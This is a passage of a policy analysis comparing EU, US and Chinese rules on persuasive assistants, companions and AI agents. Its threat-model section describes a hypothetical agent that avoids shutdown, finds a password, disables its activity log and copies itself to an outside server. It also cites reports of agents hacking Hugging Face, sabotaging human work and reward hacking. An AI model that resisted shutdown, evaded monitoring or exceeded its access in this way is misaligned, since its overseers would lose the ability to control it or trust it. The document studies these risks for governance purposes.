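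Companies routinely run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on separate groups of users. Some civil-society groups told the European Board for Digital Services that companies should publish the results for features linked to systemic risks. But these tests usually measure clicks and time spent, so the results would reveal little about beliefs unless companies also surveyed their users.

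### Have the duties changed any products?

ChatGPT provides no evidence yet because OpenAI's new duties haven't started. The clearest case from another service is TikTok Lite, which launched in France and Spain in April 2024 and gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened an investigation within weeks because TikTok hadn't assessed the risk of addiction before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards almost immediately, and in August it made a binding promise to withdraw them from the EU.

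That was an unusually easy case because the rewards were new, separate from the main app and plainly designed to increase viewing. A recommendation algorithm is harder to challenge because it is the core of the product, and the company can say that people watch because they enjoy the videos. In February 2026, two years after opening its investigation, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app was also addictive by design, citing features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and a company may replace the model behind an assistant several times in that period.

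The first decision that a company had broken the risk-assessment rules came on 28 May 2026. It concerned illegal goods on the shopping site Temu, so it gives little guidance on how the Commission would prove that a service had distorted public debate.

There is also little evidence that the safeguards companies adopt under the DSA work. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the early risk assessments and complained of a lack of data on effectiveness. The European Board for Digital Services declines to call any safeguard a "best practice" and warns that companies may choose a measure because it is cheap. It cites screen-time tools as an example of a measure that does not necessarily reduce the risk.

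Large platforms had to change their products to offer EU users a feed without profiling, but this may have had little effect on opinion. Few people change a default setting, and in the experiments on Facebook and X, switching people to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans two ways of influencing people, whatever the size of the service. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the second is exploiting people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. They took effect in February 2025.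 National authorities enforce them and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

A distorting effect is enough under the ban, even if it wasn't the objective, though the word "purposefully" seems to exclude anything a system learned by accident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended manipulation. On that reading, the ban could cover the assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which learned to encourage the harmful habits of its most susceptible users.

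Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. If the assistant in the earlier example had used invented deadlines to steer people towards the overpriced insurance, few would call one customer's $60 loss significant. But Article 5 also covers harm to "a group of persons", so an authority could try to add up the losses. The Act's introduction also mentions harm that accumulates over time, in its discussion of vulnerable people. It is still unclear how far an authority could take this reasoning, particularly for harm other than lost money. For example, if an assistant moved 1% of voters from one party to another, it would be hard to name anyone it had significantly harmed.

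The Article 5 ban also fits poorly with research on persuasion. In the UK experiments, arguing with facts worked best and manipulative tactics often added little, so a company could obey the ban and still run a highly persuasive political chatbot. This limit is partly sensible, because most people wouldn't want a law against good arguments, but it leaves other laws to deal with one company's ability to make those arguments to millions of people.

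Dependence can also fall outside the ban. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 include companions designed to increase engagement among their examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as they don't manipulate or deceive, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A companion that is simply pleasant to talk to could gradually replace a user's friends without using any banned technique.

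### Laws about the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. It presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these rules. It names four risks that developers must always assess, including harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

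This definition doesn't require a death or a financial loss, so it can include a campaign that changes few votes in each town but many across a whole country. The word "strategic" makes the definition a poor fit for flattery or a slant that nobody planned.

The number of operations is a rough guide to general ability and a worse one to persuasiveness. A common estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

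where parameters are the model's internal numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learned from. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. Yet persuasion training made this small model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The ranking models behind feeds aren't covered either, because they aren't general-purpose models.

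California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's framework borrows the law's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but the law is narrower than those figures suggest. To count, the model must also have done one of a few specific things:

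- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

California's definition covers persuasion only when it is part of one of these acts, as when an unsupervised agent swindles people out of $1 billion. A secret campaign that decided an election would not qualify, because changing someone's vote isn't one of them. A military decision aid that misled its operators would not qualify either, as long as people meaningfully supervised the strike. The definition was written with autonomous agents and weapons in mind, and mediating systems mostly fall outside it.

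These rules have changed what companies write in their safety frameworks more clearly than what they sell.

### Laws for companions and decision aids

California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, applies based on the type of product. It covers chatbots that give human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots. It may cover a general assistant with a long memory, even if its maker doesn't sell it as a companion.

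Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours and avoid producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

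SB 243 is best suited to emergencies. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night may never see a reminder, although that adds up to more than 700 hours a year. From July 2027, operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services, but these figures won't show how many users had become dependent.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator released draft rules on human-like AI for comment. They would forbid companies from designing services to replace social contact or make users addicted. Companies would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, step in when either became extreme, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

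Of the laws and drafts compared here, this one comes closest to addressing the slow harm that concerns researchers who study AI companions. But such a law could also reduce users' privacy. A company can't judge whether someone is too attached to a chatbot without watching their private conversations closely, and the Chinese state has wide powers to demand data. There is also no well-tested measure of dependence, so an automated check might interrupt users who are content and fail to notice someone who is desperate.

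The AI Act treats many decision aids used in medicine and hiring as high-risk and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them properly. It says overseers should be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, given how often wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a tool like Maven even in Europe.

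### Lawsuits after the harm

American states can also sue under ordinary consumer law. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the suits allege violations of state consumer protection laws. The states share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. Florida filed a similar suit in June.

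The states' central claim is that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that most of the complaints' examples involve physical harm or things that can lead to it, such as encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice or feeding delusions. But the states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent, and they mention harm to critical thinking. In the same suits, they raise concerns about rogue agents, citing OpenAI's admissions that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

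OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. No court has yet ruled on the eight states' allegations.

A false advertising claim can cover any kind of harm if the company denied or hid the risk. That condition also gives companies an incentive to promise less. If OpenAI had openly warned that ChatGPT flatters people and may impair their judgement, the states would have a weaker case, but the product would be no safer.

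Many state laws also prohibit unfair practices, which need not involve a lie. American courts and regulators often follow the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 statement on unfairness, under which a practice can cause substantial injury by doing "a small harm to a large number of people". This standard would fit the insurance example well, because a state could add up the overpayments. It would be less useful against a political slant or a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement, because emotional and other subjective harms are not ordinarily enough.

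Private plaintiffs usually have to prove that the product caused their own injury. Chat logs can help prove this when someone dies after a long conversation about suicide. But if heavy use of an assistant raised the risk of depression from 10% to 11%, about one in eleven depressed heavy users would be depressed because of it, and none of them could show that the assistant caused their own depression. A state that sues over misleading claims can often avoid this problem, because it may not have to prove that any particular customer was harmed.

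Lawsuits seem to change products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it. It launched ChatGPT for Teens two months after Florida's suit. Character.AI, which several families had sued, announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. California's governor had signed SB 243 earlier that month, and journalists and regulators were also pressing both companies, so we can't tell from the timing which pressure mattered most. The changes mainly protect teenagers and people in crisis, who also have the strongest cases in court.

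## Do these systems need their own threat model and governance?

Laws that address influence on people leave much of it uncovered, and California's frontier AI law mostly covers weapons and autonomous agents. Lawmakers could write separate rules for mediating systems or extend existing rules for agents to cover them. Two hypothetical examples help compare these options.

In the first case, a company updates an assistant with 100 million users shortly before a national vote on building nuclear reactors. The new training data contains more writing in favour of nuclear power, so the assistant's answers slightly favour it too. Nobody at the company planned this. In the second case, a company uses an agent to maintain its software. Training rewarded the agent for finishing jobs, and it has learned to avoid anything that interrupts them, including being switched off.

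| Part of the threat model | Assistant whose update tilts its answers | Agent that evades control |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Voters' ability to make up their own minds, and the result of the vote | People's ability to stop the agent, and every system it can reach |
| Source | A change in the training data | A goal the agent learned by accident |
| Pathway | Users ask about reactors, read a slightly one-sided answer, and some change their vote | The agent finds a password, turns off the activity log and copies itself to an outside server |
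| Conditions | Few users check another source, and nobody tested answers on this subject | The agent has the skill and the access, and no second monitor is watching |
| Severity | A small shift in one vote, which could decide a close result | Anything from a costly clean-up to a permanent loss of human control |
| Warning signs | Answers to the same questions change after the update | Requests for unneeded access, gaps in the log, false accounts of its actions |
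| Safeguards | Testing before release, a comparison group, withdrawing the update, other news sources | Narrow permissions, independent monitoring, a way to cut off its servers |

### 200,000 changed minds

Suppose that a tenth of the assistant's users ask about the reactors, and that the tilt produces a net change of mind in 2% of them:

100,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 200,000

"Net" means after subtracting anyone who moved the other way. If every user votes and these 200,000 switch from no to yes, the gap between the two sides changes by 400,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which would change the result only if the vote were very close.

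All three inputs are illustrative. The 2% is higher than the 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues estimated for their secret campaign. But their assistant seldom mentioned the campaign's subject, whereas the users here all asked about it. If only 1% of users asked and 1% of those changed their minds, the total would be 10,000. Much of the effect could fade before the vote. If 40% of it lasted a month, roughly as in the UK persuasion experiments, about 80,000 people would still hold their new view.

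None of these 200,000 people has an incident to report, because nobody has died or lost money and every statement they read may have been true. The agent's developer, by contrast, could have an incident to report before the agent had damaged anything. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), critical safety incidents under California's law include a model using deception, outside testing, to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Turning off the log to hide an escape could qualify.

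An ordinary opinion poll would miss the tilt, because the changed minds make up 0.2% of users and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A staged release could reveal it if the company surveyed people who had asked about the reactors, some on the old version and some on the new. When opinion is evenly split, a 2-point difference equals 0.04 standard deviations, so by the rule of thumb for comparing two groups, the company would need about 10,000 people in each. If it also surveyed the nine in ten users who never asked, it would need about a million in each.

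### What transfers from one danger to the other

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* offers a way to identify the safeguards the two dangers share. It describes each risk along seven dimensions: whether anyone intended the harm, whether it comes from ability or failure, whether people or AI cause it, whether several systems interact, whether feedback is involved, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or indirect. It then lists safeguards for each answer.

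The harms in both examples are unintended, so investigating the causes of failures should help with both. But capability tests give much better warning of the agent's harm, because that harm comes from high capability, while the assistant's comes from a failure to stay even-handed. The assistant's harm also depends on what voters do with its answers, so studies of real-world use are more important for the assistant.

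| Warning sign or safeguard | Tilted assistant | Evading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing behaviour before and after an update | Useful | Useful, unless the agent behaves differently in tests |
| Capability tests | Of little use | Useful |
| Limits on access to passwords and servers | Of no use | Useful |
| Surveys with a comparison group | Useful | Of no use |
| Withdrawing the update | Works until the vote | Works until the agent copies itself |
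| Newspapers and rival assistants | Useful, if they don't share the tilt | Of little use |

The 2025 paper acknowledges that sorting risks this way takes judgement. It classes a sudden AI takeover as a risk whose effects stay mostly with the people involved, although its example ends in human extinction.

The paper also traces the steps from source to harm to see where people could intervene. For a sudden takeover, most safeguards come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. For a gradual loss of control, they come late, because the source is a general ability that people want. The tilted assistant allows both early and late safeguards. Few customers want an accidental tilt, so the company loses little by removing it before release, and withdrawing the update afterwards still helps.

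*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists seven warning signs from earlier work: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, wrongly generalised goals, and drift in a model's behaviour. Only manipulation and drift apply readily to an assistant that has no plan of its own. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) profiles the uncontrolled agent as a new kind of threat actor, because existing methods assume human adversaries, but investigators would find no threat actor of either kind behind such an assistant's slanted answers.

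### The case for separate treatment

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) argues that different threat models can require conflicting technical work. It distinguishes three aims that researchers call "alignment": making a system do its task reliably, keeping it from worsening social trends, and preventing an AI takeover. Unlike a takeover, which requires a highly competent system, social harm can also come from an incompetent one.

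Fixing one danger can therefore worsen the other. A model that makes fewer factual errors spreads less misinformation, but it could also be better at evading oversight, so researchers who worry about takeover may object unless the developer adds specific countermeasures. Similarly, training an assistant to push back against users' false beliefs could reduce sycophancy, but it would also give the developer more power over what people believe.

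Jha and colleagues also warn that a vague legal duty can lead to the wrong test. The EU AI Act calls for evaluating models with appropriate tools but doesn't distinguish between these aims. A regulator worried about biased answers might commission a test of whether a model can copy itself, which wouldn't detect the tilt towards nuclear power.

They give examples of these conflicts and suggest experiments to measure how common or serious the conflicts are, but they don't run those experiments. They also accept that some work, such as filtering training data and having outsiders evaluate models, serves several aims. They recommend separate conference tracks and reviewers, a much smaller step than separate laws.

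The argument for separate laws relies more on the practical differences between the two examples. A regulator needs to track how small effects add up over time for the tilt, and needs an immediate alarm for the escape. An election or media authority may be best placed to judge the tilt, but it is unlikely to know how to shut down a runaway agent.

Responsibility can differ too. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across so many actors that traditional accountability is inadequate. In the example, one company made the update and can withdraw it, so this problem doesn't arise. It would arise if five companies' assistants had the same bias because they had learned from the same websites. Responsibility for an agent's actions doesn't always lie with a single company either, since one may train the agent and another may give it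 the passwords.

### The case against separation

The two dangers may have a common cause. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. An agent that cheats on a test to finish a job does much the same. If flawed training targets cause both, separate groups of researchers could waste time duplicating each other's work.

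However, faults that share a cause may not share a fix. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to answer consistently, for example when a question is reworded. Africa and Mani tried seven of these methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given various faults. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. But each of the seven increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12–42% of runs.

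The proposed explanation is that consistency training tends to remove erratic behaviour and strengthen stable behaviour, and a sycophantic model can agree with users very consistently. The sycophancy test only checked whether models confirmed wrong answers to one type of arithmetic problem. Faults that researchers induce may also behave differently from accidental ones. Even so, a developer who changes a training method should test for both faults afterwards.

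Separate rules could also miss cases where one danger leads to the other. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), researchers asked AI agents to build a news recommender from 359 articles, 46% of which the researchers had labelled as misinformation. The articles with the most engagement were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to trade accuracy against business results. Across the study, agents in teams checked for problems less often than single agents did, and more often ignored or deflected the problems. The engagement figures were artificial, but a company could easily give agents the same job. A threat model for agents that covers only escape would miss a harmful feed that they built on request.

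An agent could also evade oversight by influencing the people who oversee it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 108 people worked for half an hour on realistic tasks with documents of 40,000 words. An AI system that tried to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. People who test for manipulation and people who test for loss of control should therefore share their results, even if they work under different laws.

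The last argument is that work on one kind of AI risk draws attention away from another. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a "distraction argument", which holds that concern about extinction takes money and talent away from work on harms that people already suffer. Someone more worried about extinction could make the same complaint about research on feeds. Roytburg and Miller want safety and ethics researchers to work together, and argue that a safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable.

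A study of 6,442 papers from 12 conferences found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. This is good evidence of a social divide, but it can't show whether work on one danger reduces work on the other. The divide also doesn't match the one between agents and mediating systems, since safety researchers study sycophancy too. Jha and colleagues call proposals to unify the two fields premature, because researchers who rarely collaborate may have conflicting goals.

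### One framework with two sets of indicators

A third option is to keep one framework and measure the two dangers separately. Chin and colleagues provide a possible basis for this by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose control in this sense even if no AI system gains it.

On this definition, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change goals, they need a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, they need enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and the people and machines they rely on must have compatible goals. The tilted assistant mainly damages observing, because voters get a distorted picture before they decide. The agent damages acting, because people can no longer switch it off. Its goals also conflict with its owner's.

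Chin and colleagues define loss of control very broadly. They also apply the term to a drunk truck driver and a bus company that plans routes from incomplete data, and they say that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. A regulator couldn't investigate every such case. They partly address this by saying that control exists at several levels, so losing it at a low level doesn't necessarily affect anything more important, but a usable framework would still need a scale of severity.

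Others already group the two dangers together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts gradual changes that give AI systems more economic, cultural and governmental influence as one of the routes to loss of control. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, puts loss of human agency under existential risks, alongside weapons and military escalation, but assesses each separately. Testing a model alone can't show whether its users have become dependent, so the indicator for loss of human agency would also need data about people.

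*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. This is consistent with a combined framework, where persuasive ability could appear once, with one pathway leading to a distorted vote and another to an employee giving an AI agent a password.

A regulator could keep one register of models and updates and run one office for reports. Companies would have to report any attempt to disable a monitor immediately. To cover influence, they might also have to report any update that moved opinion on a subject by more than one percentage point among people who asked about it. The 2-point shift on nuclear power would exceed that limit even though no single conversation did serious harm.

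The limit of one point is arbitrary, and reliably detecting a shift that small would take about 40,000 people in each group. A company with 100 million users could manage this for a few important subjects, but a small one couldn't. Even so, the combined approach seems better than either alternative, because completely separate systems would handle the overlapping cases badly and a single set of thresholds would miss the tilt.

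### The free-speech objection

Rules on influence face free-speech objections that rules on runaway agents mostly avoid, because many people would defend an assistant's freedom to discuss nuclear power but few would defend an agent's right to copy itself to another server. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, considers whether rules on influence might violate the rights of the AI system, its users or its developer. Philosophers commonly reject the idea that current AI systems have such rights, because they think these systems aren't conscious and have no interests for a right to protect, though some say we can't be sure.

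Users have a stronger claim. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a restriction on speech needs adequate justification if people want to hear it, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. He relies on a 1972 case in which the US government had refused Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, a visa to attend a university event. The Supreme Court acknowledged the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him but let the refusal stand. Eugene Volokh and colleagues warn that restricting what AI says about abortion or climate change would keep users from arguments they might find persuasive.

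The same interest can support regulation. The philosopher Marciel bases a right to information partly on each citizen's interest in having well-informed fellow citizens. Brown notes that this right could mean leaving providers of information alone, or requiring them to present different views fairly. On the second reading, a voter could demand that the company fix the tilted assistant.

Developers may also have speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make protected expressive choices when they use their own standards to select and order posts. Some scholars reply that a ranking algorithm only predicts what users will like. Brown doubts that this makes it less expressive, since an editor who prints whatever readers find engaging also makes an editorial choice. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) adds that a duty to disclose how recommendations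 work could plausibly count as compelled speech, so even modest rules might face a challenge in US courts.

The accidental tilt is harder to defend as speech. Brown describes a test from an earlier American case, which requires expressive conduct to be intended to convey a message that its audience would recognise. The company never meant to support nuclear power, and its users didn't know that it was doing so. Perversely, though, this reasoning could give a company more protection if it said that it had tilted the answers on purpose.

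Governments could also abuse such rules. Brown cites the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert, who oppose laws requiring labels on AI-generated political content because officials would have a reason to examine inconvenient messages more closely. Officials who chose the test questions for assistants would face the same temptation. Using independent auditors who publish their questions would reduce this risk. Comparing answers before and after an update would also help, although correcting an old slant would look like introducing a new one.

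### Paternalism, and the line between persuasion and manipulation

Some people want an assistant that flatters them, and an adult may reasonably ask why a regulator should object. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the older question of when, if ever, it is right to influence someone's choices for their own good. Developers already face this question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that training a model to promote well-being means choosing between what users want now and what they say they want after reflection.

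The paternalism objection is weak in the nuclear example, because the vote also affects people who never used the assistant. It is much stronger for an AI companion that is likely to harm only its user, who is happy with it. In that case, a regulator could require the company to offer a less flattering setting and let adults choose whether to use it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) suggests another mild measure, having the assistant prompt users to reconsider when they repeatedly seek validation for a weak idea. That prompt is a nudge, but so is any default the company would choose instead.

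The hardest practical problem is distinguishing manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The most dangerous forms of manipulation leave people unaware of how their judgement was shaped, according to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), so regulators can't rely on complaints to find it. Researchers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Software that enforced one side's definition could block an honest doctor's warning because it appealed to fear. Training models to be truthful can also backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

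Regulators can avoid some of this difficulty by judging a system's overall pattern of influence instead of individual messages. They could forbid companies to sell influence over answers without telling users, whether the arguments were good or bad. In the nuclear example, each answer might be accurate and reasonable, so a ban on manipulation probably wouldn't apply. But if the company had to compare answers before and after every update, the comparison could still reveal the tilt, and the company would then have to remove it or defend it in public.
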